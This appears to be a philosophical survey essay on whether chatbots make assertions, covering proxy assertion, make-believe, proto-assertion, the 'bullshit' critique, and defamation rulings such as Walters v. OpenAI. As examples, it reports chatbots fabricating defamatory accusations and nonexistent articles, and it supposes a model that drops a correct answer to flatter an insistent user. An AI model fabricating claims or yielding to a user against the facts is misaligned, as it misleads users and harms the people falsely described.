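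Almotahari argues on moral grounds that chatbots don't have discursive respect for us, though this may seem an odd claim about chatbots that developers have trained to be helpful. Suppose two people are doing something together that depends on cooperation, and one takes proper account of the other. If the other doesn't reciprocate, he is "mooching". So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari thinks we don't owe them respect, and infers that they don't have discursive respect for us.

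The argument depends largely on whether we owe chatbots no such consideration. Someone who thinks that a chatbot takes proper account of its users' goals can accept the principle about reciprocity and conclude that users owe it some consideration. A more cautious opponent could say that chatbots have "quasi-respect", which has the same effect on a conversation but creates no obligations. Almotahari replies that creating obligations is essential to what respect does, so nothing that lacks this feature could replace it. This reply is consistent, but it makes whether a chatbot can tell someone the date of a treaty depend on the chatbot's moral standing, which is at least as hard to settle.

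His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge and allows that others may use the word more widely. He doesn't deny that people learn things from chatbots. Chatbots may be like reliable clocks, which we can learn the time from even though they make no assertions, but he thinks some kinds of animal signalling might be a better comparison.

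### Speaking for someone else

Losing credibility is certainly bad for OpenAI, even if it isn't bad for ChatGPT, so perhaps a person or company makes the assertion and the chatbot only delivers it. Nickel proposed this idea, called proxy assertion, for machines in 2013. He compares a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but her father is responsible for what she says. Nickel thinks that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or else with nobody.

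In the father's case it is obvious who is speaking through the child, but with a chatbot it is often unclear who is speaking. Williams and Bayne draw on Freiman's point that an algorithm generates the outputs with no direct human involvement. Somebody chose the words in a recording of "Please mind the gap", but nobody at OpenAI chose to say that a treaty dates from 1529, and most people there have presumably never thought about the treaty's date.

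Green and Michel (2022) discuss a case that avoids this problem. A police department uses an AI system to issue fines for traffic offences, and implicitly endorses whatever the system produces. Because of this blanket endorsement, it is natural to say that the department has accused a driver of speeding, even if no officer has looked at the case. By contrast, the providers of general chatbots tend to warn users that the answers may be wrong.

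Butlin and Viebahn have another objection, which applies even to the police department. They distinguish someone who reads out a prepared script from a spokesperson who has some freedom to decide what to say. The script reader only passes on someone else's words, while the spokesperson makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. If chatbots are like spokespeople, they need all the abilities that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. If they are like script readers, there seems to be nothing special about them. Arora accepts something close to this, and says that talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions too.

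Williams and Bayne object that this ignores how much more a chatbot does than a clock. That matters to them because they want to explain why chatbots seem to assert things. It matters less to someone who thinks chatbots assert nothing, since that person can accept that chatbots and clocks are alike in this respect. The difficulty about who has endorsed the sentence is more serious, because a proxy has to speak for someone.

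### Make-believe

Mallory, whose view is called fictionalism, thinks that users take part in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who tells them things, so his view doesn't need a hidden speaker. He also holds that the outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only within the game, which is close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning. But someone who thinks that the outputs do have meaning can treat only the assertion as make-believe. On that version, the sentence about the treaty is really false, even though no real speaker asserts it.

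The theory of make-believe comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children pretend the floor is lava, the floor is a prop, and its real features determine what the players should imagine. Anything can be a prop, whatever its maker intended. For example, an actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, though the farmer didn't grow it for that. Walton even allows that cracks in a rock could work as a story if they happened to spell one out. So a text can serve as a prop even if nobody meant anything by it.

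People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but she learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a user learns in a similar way when she asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou". He compares chatbots to scientific instruments.

Mallory uses the theory to reinterpret a famous story about ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory thinks she was more likely imagining a therapist while knowing there wasn't one. He accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots, but he thinks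 people can find meaning in the outputs without being deluded.

Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators. On Mallory's view, the two don't differ deeply in their ability to perform speech acts, and chatbots are just better props. Williams and Bayne think a chatbot is closer than a calculator to being a speaker, in substance and not just in appearance. This objection won't persuade anyone who denies that chatbots are speakers. A simpler objection is that many users don't seem to be pretending. A pupil who asks for the date of a treaty and writes down the answer believes it. Mallory can say the same of someone who uses the boot to find Crotone, since she ends up with an ordinary belief about Italy. But the comparison with a boot works because she knows that Italy isn't really one, and it is doubtful that everyone who relies on a chatbot similarly thinks that it isn't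 really speaking.

### Who owes the user an apology

If a chatbot gives someone a false answer and neither it nor anyone else has asserted it, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Philosophers already discuss "responsibility gaps" of this kind in connection with self-driving cars. In 2018 Elaine Herzberg became the first person to die in a collision with one. Some philosophers argue that nobody could properly be responsible for such a death, because nobody both controlled the car and could have foreseen what it would do. Others reply that it was just an accident, or that the company should have tested the car more. (The human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.)

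In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that speech creates a clearer responsibility gap. A person who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you in particular to be right and to have a good reason for saying so. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong. When the user complains, Alexa outputs an apology and a promise to be more careful. The wording is appropriate, but Alexa doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything.

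Löhr thinks proxy assertion can't fill this gap, because we can't make sense of the conversation without attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself. He thinks we can either deny that chatbots really speak, which leaves us with no good way to describe what they do, or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option.

Someone who thinks that chatbots assert nothing can reasonably reply that nobody broke a commitment to the user, because nobody told her anything. She is in the position of someone with a faulty watch, who may have a complaint against the manufacturer, but not about being told something false. Mallory's theory also gives us a way to describe the conversation, since the promise can be part of the game. This reply doesn't explain cases where the false statement is about somebody else as well. If a chatbot tells your neighbours that you are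 a thief, it seems beside the point that they were using a faulty instrument.

### What courts have decided

Judges have had to decide this sort of case in defamation law without a theory of assertion. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open the link. After more queries, it produced a summary in which somebody had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Nobody had made that accusation. Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and, the ABA Journal reports, never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI.

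On 19 May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the test under Georgia law is whether a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output in this way. Its reasons, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, were that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", that he had seen repeated warnings about errors, and that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data.

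The court's ruling was much narrower than the view that chatbots assert nothing. It considered what one well-informed reader could take from one output, not whether ChatGPT has beliefs or interests. A reader who knew less might have been entitled to take the same words as fact. Walters also lost on two independent grounds. He hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

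The warnings seem a doubtful reason to deny that an output states facts. In a brief that Law360 described in *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true. Someone who hedges like this still spreads the story. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) includes the related reply that providers advertise their products as generally reliable and admit only a risk of error. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, adds that the court's assumption about readers may become harder to sustain as people trust chatbots more.

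In July 2026 a Delaware court declined to follow *Walters* at an early stage of another case. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 outputs, including one that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google didn't argue that any of them were true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because its warnings meant that no reasonable person would rely on the outputs. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss it. She pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, whereas she had no evidence about which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require anyone to have believed the statement.

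Her ruling leaves the main question open, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. It does show that, under American law, the relevant state of mind is that of the people responsible for the outputs, not the chatbot's. Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he must eventually prove that those people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Starbuck says he had warned Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared.

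He also alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the output of a system he said constantly got things wrong. Adams let the allegations stand for now because at this stage she only had to decide whether they could possibly be true.

German courts have gone further. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for a publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The publisher said Google's AI had mixed it up with unrelated companies.

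German law normally treats a search engine as an intermediary, which becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court treated the overviews differently. The overviews reorganise the sources into a new text and make claims that appear in none of them, and Google controls the system that produces them. The court therefore regarded them as Google's own content. It also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, because in its view an overview reads like a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be unreliable. This is an important difference from what Riehl saw. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it disagreed and planned to appeal.

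Vetrugno lists three similar German rulings. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm relied on competition law, and a court in Hamburg applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

The Munich order forbids Google to "assert" (*behaupten*) the claims about the publisher or to disseminate them. This is close to proxy assertion, except that it relies on Google's control of the system, whereas Green and Michel's example relies on endorsement. The order gives defenders of proxy assertion an answer to the objection that nobody stands behind the output. It gives them only limited support, though, because control also makes companies responsible for many things that are not speech, such as faulty brakes. A court can assign responsibility by deciding who must pay or stop, whether or not anyone has asserted anything.

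A case in Minnesota may be a better test than *Walters* of how readers interpret these outputs. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, customers cancelled contracts after the overview appeared, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. If the customers left because of the overview, at least some readers took it as a statement of fact.

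## The view that chatbots assert, fully or in part

Perhaps Google's overview did make an assertion, and the customers who took it as a statement of fact were mistaken only in believing it. Williams and Bayne think there is a strong initial case that chatbots make assertions, and that philosophers who deny this should at least explain why it seems true. They end up accepting the weaker claim that chatbots do something partway towards asserting.

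### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

One reason to think chatbots assert is that they have the function of informing people. Butlin and Viebahn trace this function to post-training, and Williams and Bayne add that it also comes from how people use chatbots. Chatbots still exist partly because their answers are informative often enough to be worth having. This fits accounts of assertion such as Michael Dummett's, on which assertions aim at truth. But bathroom scales also exist because they inform people, so having this function can't be enough by itself to make something capable of assertion.

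Bathroom scales do only one thing, though, while a chatbot can also ask questions, give warnings, quote people and play games. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a corrupt mayor, and the story includes the sentence "The mayor is Edwin Marsh." She won't complain that no such mayor exists, but she could reasonably do so if she had asked who runs her town and got the same sentence. Williams and Bayne think it is natural to say that the two outputs differ in force, in Frege's sense.

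Someone who thinks that chatbots assert nothing has to describe the difference another way. Mallory could say that the user imagines a storyteller in one case and an informant in the other. That is coherent, but it places the difference in the user's imagination, and the chatbot's behavior differs too. The chatbot may, for example, search the web for the mayor's name only when the user asks the factual question.

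The remaining reason is that chatbots behave like speakers who have made a claim. People who assert something should defend it against challenges, as Brandom requires, but they should also explain why they think it is true, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive degree. They think this behaviour makes the case for assertion much stronger for chatbots than for clocks or recorded announcements, though they don't infer directly from it that chatbots assert things.

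How strongly a chatbot's retractions suggest that it makes assertions depends on what prompts them. If it dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1529 and withdraws the date when a user cites the treaty's text, it is behaving like someone who has made a claim. But if it would give up the correct date just as readily because a user insisted on the wrong one, it is only going along with the user.

### Proto-assertion

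Williams and Bayne use the term "proto-assertion" for speech that has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. One example is a toddler who is asked "What did you do today?" and answers "Zoo!" She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says so in a full sentence, but she may not meet the conditions that philosophers usually set for assertion, so it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne compare her to an infant who can take a few hesitant steps but is not quite a walker yet.

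They think chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters. They don't claim that the two are alike in other ways, or even have the same mix of features. They suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion, but take no firm position on this.

The comparison helps because toddlers are a hard case for the other theories. Nobody would say that the girl is speaking on someone else's behalf, or that her father is only pretending she has told him something. Most of the standard objections to chatbot assertion also seem to apply to her, which casts doubt on those objections.

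One objection is that a chatbot can't assert what it doesn't understand, and can't understand "red" or "feathery" without having seen or touched anything. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding can be partial, as when blind people have some grasp of "red" and deaf people have some grasp of "loud". Understanding words like "infinity", "gene" and "wrong" is mostly a matter of knowing what follows from what, and models may be good at that. A toddler who says "dino!" at a picture may have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is, and Williams and Bayne think a chatbot's grasp of many concepts may be considerably firmer than hers. Most leading chatbots now also process images and sound, so the objection no longer fits them well.

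Williams and Bayne also allow for in-between cases of belief and intention. Philosophers disagree about whether animals have beliefs and whether delusions are beliefs, and many think some of these states fall between belief and non-belief. Williams and Bayne cite probing studies as evidence of belief-like states in models. For intentions, they cite experiments by Todd and colleagues on "function vectors", patterns of internal activity that represent a task such as naming a country's capital or finding the opposite of a word. Researchers could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts by intervening on such a pattern. The pattern guides what the model does, somewhat as an intention would. But the experiments are evidence for only part of what many theories of assertion require, because an intention to tell somebody something is partly about that person, unlike a pattern for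 naming capitals.

The objection about other minds is easier to answer. Children under three arguably can't form the layered thoughts about other people's thoughts that Grice's account requires. If they can still make proto-assertions, some sensitivity to what the listener knows and needs may be enough, and Williams and Bayne think models may have that.

Butlin and Viebahn's remaining requirement is that others can sanction the speaker. Parents rely more on what a child says as she becomes more accurate, and she learns from corrections such as "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros." But she isn't sensitive to her reputation as an adult would be, and losing credibility is not really bad for her. Chatbots also meet the requirement only partly, which Williams and Bayne take as further evidence that chatbots are proto-asserters. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that the child at least has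 interests, so her parents could make a loss of trust matter to her. It is much less clear that anyone could make it matter to a chatbot.

The thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints also meets part of the requirement, which is a problem for Williams and Bayne because proto-assertion would be a trivial idea if that were enough. They reply that the thermometer lacks nearly everything else. It can't defend a reading or switch from reporting to joking, and it has nothing like beliefs or intentions. If engineers added all these features, Williams and Bayne think it would be less obvious that the thermometer couldn't make even proto-assertions. This seems right, and it explains why the original example is so persuasive. But they don't say which features matter most or how many a system needs, so their account leaves open whether a thermometer with half of them could make proto-assertions.

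I think we would treat the toddler as telling her father where she went even if we didn't expect her to talk properly soon. A child whose speech never developed any further would still seem to be telling him. But that child, like the toddler, went to the zoo, remembers it and wants him to know. The toddler's example shows that assertion has borderline cases, but whether chatbots are among them depends on whether they have anything like her memory and her wish to tell him.

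### Whether a speech act can be partial

Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, calling promising, asserting and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions" in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote. Betting is a good example. A novice who hands over ten pounds has either placed a bet or not, even if she barely understands the odds.

Williams and Bayne mostly discuss the capacity to assert, and a capacity can come in degrees even if its exercise doesn't. Someone learning chess improves gradually, but each of her moves is either legal or illegal. So both sides could be right. But then calling a chatbot a proto-asserter wouldn't settle whether it asserted anything when it gave the wrong date for the treaty. To answer that, Williams and Bayne need to claim that an individual act can be partly an assertion.

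Contract law suggests that partial assertion is possible. In English and American law, a sixteen-year-old who agrees to buy a guitar can usually back out, but the adult seller can't. Lawyers accept that the agreement has some of the effects of an ordinary contract and lacks others. Assertion also has effects that might occur separately, such as the speaker's duty to defend the claim and the listener's right to refer challengers back to the speaker.

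In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, a talk to dialogue researchers, Schlangen (2025) argues that chatbots can't produce that last effect. If a friend tells you that the museum is open on Mondays and you pass this on, you can answer a complaint by saying that she told you. Schlangen follows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in calling this passing the buck. He thinks nobody can pass the buck to a chatbot because nobody can sanction it, a
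 premise he shares with Butlin and Viebahn. In his view, a chatbot's outputs can change what people believe without entitling them to believe it. People may stop using Claude if it gives bad answers, and Anthropic may retrain it, but Schlangen thinks this provides only "some semblance of accountability".

Schlangen concludes that chatbots don't assert at all. Williams and Bayne could accept most of what he says and treat entitlement as the part of assertion that chatbots lack. Proto-assertion is then a stable idea, but the label isn't very informative. A user may want to know whether she can pass responsibility for defending a claim back to the chatbot, and she can't learn that from the label alone. She also needs to know which features of assertion the chatbot's output has.

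Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, makes a more serious objection to treating assertion as a matter of degree. He distinguishes norm-sensitivity, which is adjusting one's outputs to fit the rules, from norm-responsibility, which is recognising that the rules bind oneself and treating one's claims as one's own. He thinks they differ in kind. If so, a chatbot could get better at following the rules of assertion without getting any closer to being a responsible speaker.

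In Leighton's example, a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and apologises when a user points out that it is Canberra. The chatbot might make the same mistake in a new conversation, which Leighton takes to show that it never really revised anything. This is weak evidence, because a man with severe amnesia may forget by morning that his wife corrected him, but he still asserts the falsehood when he repeats it. Leighton can reply that the man would recognise the claim as his own if she reminded him. He argues that even when a chatbot can retrieve earlier conversations, retrieving a statement is not the same as owning it.

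His argument therefore depends on the claim that models have no awareness of themselves as speakers. He infers this from the fact that they work by generating probable text. As with intentions, a description of a person's neurons would also leave out such awareness, so the inference needs more support than he gives it.

### Changing the concept or choosing a framework

Cappelen and Dever suggested in 2021 that philosophers should revise the standards for assertion instead of asking how far chatbots meet the existing ones. They predicted that theories of assertion, like theories of names, would prove too human-centred, and that removing the human-specific features would produce a notion of assertion that machines can satisfy. They expected this to improve the theory of human assertion as well.

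On John MacFarlane's account, one of the candidates Cappelen and Dever list, someone who asserts a proposition commits herself to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. In a person, making that commitment presumably involves understanding and accepting an obligation. A version for machines might require only that the system reliably withdraw claims shown to be untrue, and many chatbots might then qualify. Cappelen and Dever also suggest testing such theories by whether they make assertion the kind of act that gives its audience as much knowledge as possible. They find Williamson's knowledge rule "tempting" for this reason.

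Cappelen and Dever didn't carry the project out in that book, partly because neither saw much need for a theory of assertion. Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. Dever is sympathetic to Peter Hanks's view that applying a property to something already commits you to its having that property. Hanks applies this even to wasps trained to detect landmines. By flying to an object, the wasp sorts it with other things that smell of explosives. On this view, if the credit-scoring program SmartCredit classifies Lucie as high risk, it commits itself to her being high risk.

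Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither supply the revised theory nor show that it is better than its rivals by any standard that both sides accept. They also doubt that the existing theories are too human-centred. The objection is fair, but it would no longer apply if someone produced a good theory.

It is also hard to know how far to revise an account of assertion. A thermometer that corrects itself after complaints comes close to satisfying the stripped-down version of MacFarlane's account. Hanks's view has difficulty with Frege's sentence about umbrella salesmen, because the speaker describes the weather as rainy without taking a stand on whether it is. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that such sentences raise a question for Hanks, and stories raise a similar one. If every description were a commitment, a chatbot would be as committed to the fictional mayor as to the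 real one, and we would lose one of the best reasons to think that chatbots assert things.

Leighton thinks there is no single answer to whether chatbots really speak, because the main theories of meaning set different conditions. Followers of Grice will say no, because they require a speaker to have intentions about the listener's beliefs. Philosophers who base meaning on causal contact with the world disagree about whether a model can inherit that contact from the people who wrote its training text. Those who base meaning on biological function disagree about whether a function designed by engineers could replace a biological one.

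Leighton recommends starting from what is compatible with all the theories. For example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and mentions a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. The exchange has worked, whichever theory is correct. Leighton would add further conditions only where they help with a particular purpose. He thinks explaining how people get things done with chatbots doesn't require attributing intentions to the chatbots. Deciding who is to blame for a harmful falsehood does require the idea of a responsible agent. On his view, the outputs can function as claims in a discussion, but the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the system.

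This is sensible advice for practical purposes, but Leighton overstates how much the parties agree. He says most of them accept that models have no mental states, whereas Williams and Bayne think models may well have states that are partly like beliefs. A follower of Grice who came to think that chatbots have the right intentions would conclude that they speak, and she wouldn't have to change her theory. Choosing a framework therefore can't settle the part of the dispute that is about what models are like.

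### What developers write

Companies that make chatbots write as if their models assert things. Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The document's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate and playing a character as examples of performative assertions. So the norms cover "The mayor is Edwin Marsh" when a user asks about her town, but not when she asks for a story. Anthropic has in effect turned Williams and Bayne's point about different modes into a rule.

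OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Earlier versions ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

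These documents are good evidence of what the developers want the outputs to do. They may also help make the outputs do it, since Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. This supports the claim that some outputs have the function of informing people. It doesn't show that anyone can sanction Claude, or that Claude has beliefs.

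A ranking like OpenAI's doesn't presuppose that the model asserts anything. The makers of a pregnancy test would also rank a correct result above an inconclusive one, and an inconclusive result above a wrong one. Anthropic's rule does depend on a difference between presenting something as fact and merely performing it. But a newspaper relies on the same difference when it fact-checks its news reports and not its short stories, and nobody concludes from this that the newspaper itself is a speaker.

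Anthropic goes further than a newspaper, because it wrote the constitution with Claude as the main intended reader. But Askell and colleagues say they describe Claude in human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect it to reason with the human concepts it learned from human text, and because they think it may be good to encourage some human-like qualities. They could have the same reasons for writing about Claude's "assertions". If telling a model that it makes sincere assertions leads it to produce fewer falsehoods, a developer has a good reason to tell it that, whether or not the claim is true.

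The rules also don't show that the models follow them. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. OpenAI similarly admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a line quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

The rules may matter more for what users can expect of the companies. A company can aim for true answers without endorsing every answer, so the rules don't give defenders of proxy assertion the blanket endorsement that Green and Michel's police department provides. But the rules make it awkward for a developer to say that users should never have taken a chatbot's answers as statements of fact, since the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that people can take that way.

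## The view that models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers think that chatbots only appear to be trying to tell the truth, even if developers train them to give true answers. On this view, the invented meanings of PGGB are bullshit, in the sense Harry Frankfurt gave the word in a 1986 essay.

### Bullshitters and liars

A liar and a bullshitter both pretend to be telling the truth, but they hide different things. A used-car dealer who says a gearbox is sound when he knows it is failing is hiding the truth, so he has to pay attention to it. Another dealer says the same without ever having looked at the gearbox, because that sells cars. He may even be right, but he is hiding that he doesn't care whether he is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that the bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to".

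Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because the bullshitter ignores the truth altogether. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He doesn't know or care whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), or whether anyone believes it, as long as people think he is sincere.

Not all of Frankfurt's own examples involve pretence. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was not trying to make him believe that she knew how such a dog feels.

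### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, as the second dealer does, and "soft" if he doesn't, as in Pascal's case. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because they think this follows whether or not it has intentions:

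- If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
- If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text, not accurate text.

Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, because it sounds human and people often say true things, but they point out that good human bullshitters are often right too.

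Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires trying to mislead people about what one is doing. Developers refined ChatGPT through something like artificial selection, and many philosophers think that selection can give a thing a function, and perhaps something like an intention. If ChatGPT's function is to pass for a speaker with beliefs, it is in a sense trying to mislead people in this way. Hicks and colleagues admit that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind. They add that the user may be a bullshitter even if ChatGPT isn't. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay without caring whether it is true wants the marker to think an attentive person wrote it. Mark Liberman of Language Log, who thinks models have no motives, calls the outputs "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

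Hicks and colleagues reject the word "lying" because lying, unlike bullshit, requires some concern with what is true. They reject "hallucination" partly because chatbots don't perceive anything. They also point out that the same process produces a chatbot's true and false outputs, so nothing unusual happens when it gets something wrong. This point isn't very persuasive, because someone who misremembers a date uses the same memory with which she usually recalls dates correctly, and we still say she has made a mistake.

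They also worry that the word lets companies blame the model and suggests that connecting the model to real sources would fix the problem. They say such attempts had largely failed, but their evidence is from 2023, when ChatGPT still regularly got mathematical questions wrong even with access to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha. We would have to measure how much such tools help now, whatever we call the errors.

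### Indifference without aims

One objection is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. The blog post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* says that calling ChatGPT indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. On this view, ChatGPT can't care about anything, unlike the car dealer, who could have cared about the gearbox.

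Hicks and colleagues anticipate part of this. They agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, though a rock can't care about anything either. They think ChatGPT is different because it produces text and seems to perform speech acts. But a speaking clock also produces sentences without having any intentions, and nobody thinks it is bullshitting when it gives the right time, because its makers built it to follow the time. So a lack of intentions doesn't by itself show that a machine's output is bullshit. That depends on whether the machine's design connects its output to the facts, which Hicks and colleagues discuss only in their second case.

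Fisher grants that indifference can be the mere absence of an attitude. She objects that something without intentions, like the ants in Williams and Bayne's example, doesn't say anything. If so, ChatGPT can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. But she thinks Hicks and colleagues are broadly right about how models behave, so she offers a definition that doesn't mention mental states. A system is "mindlessly bullshitting" if it issues propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether that content is true or false.

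A chatbot that writes a story on request is not bullshitting by this definition, because the user didn't ask for facts. A chatbot can also stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT placed it at a garden party or similar event in the summer of 1992, and described Major emerging soaked and smiling. When she repeated the prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of it. Other users were still getting false stories, so she doesn't think OpenAI had solved the problem, but the second answer illustrates what checking could achieve.

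Fisher would count several procedures as assessment, such as comparing a draft with online sources before the user sees it or retrieving the answer from a database. These count even if the answer is false or the sources are poor, just as people who actually rely on poor evidence are not bullshitters.

Fisher's definition is an improvement, but it is unclear what counts as assessing something. In one method she mentions, other language models check whether the draft's content appears in reference texts. If a checking model reaches its verdict by predicting words, someone could ask whether anything has assessed the verdict. Fisher can answer that the procedure as a whole takes account of the truth. But then a single network might do the same without consulting any sources, if some internal state registers that a statement is false and makes the network less likely to output it. Whether this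 happens depends on whether models have anything like beliefs.

### Judging the output

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) propose that we ignore the speaker and look for bullshit in the text itself. Wyatt sets out their three reasons in *Output first*.

They first argue that models tuned for correctness in post-training appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Yet these models still produce some bullshit, which an account based on indifference can't explain. They also think the comparison with human bullshitters treats models too much like people, since it is highly contentious whether a model could ever be concerned about the truth. Finally, they object that Hicks and colleagues' account counts everything a chatbot produces as bullshit. In Wyatt's example, ChatGPT gives a philosopher a list of five recent articles, none of which exists, while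 Claude reviews the philosopher's draft and finds real flaws in it. Of the two outputs, only the list seems to be bullshit.

Gunkel and Coghlan therefore look for flaws such as falsity, exaggeration and "damning shallowness". Wyatt thinks they need a more detailed account, and proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He draws on Florian Cova's work on bullshit that tracks the truth. In one example, a waiter describes a dish of sardines in oil to a tourist as "the Prince of the Seas" in a sauce made from the fruits of Provence. An experienced diner might have guessed what the dish was, because the name bears some relation to it, but the description is still empty talk.

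Hicks and colleagues explicitly accept that correct answers can be bullshit, but they could object that Wyatt's definition no longer separates bullshit from honest error. A historian who carefully checks a date in an archive may still get it wrong because of a misprint in the catalogue. If her answer doesn't further any aim of the person who asked, she has produced bullshit by Wyatt's definition, while someone who guessed the date correctly has not. This may be a good definition of a useless answer, but we can't use it to determine whether chatbots disregard the truth.

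### The word and its effects

In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. Tigard thinks that doing it properly requires recognising bullshit and knowing how language models work and what they produce.

Andrew Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan answer Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. This criticism seems fair to Fisher and to Gunkel and Coghlan, who mostly replace the definition of bullshit instead of showing that ChatGPT doesn't meet the original one. Routledge's rebuttal has a semantic part and a pragmatic part.

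In the semantic part, he argues that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that we can learn something about what language models are for from why it fails. He draws on several philosophical accounts of function. Larry Wright holds that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, so the heart's function is to pump blood. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas instead connect an artefact's function with plans for using it.

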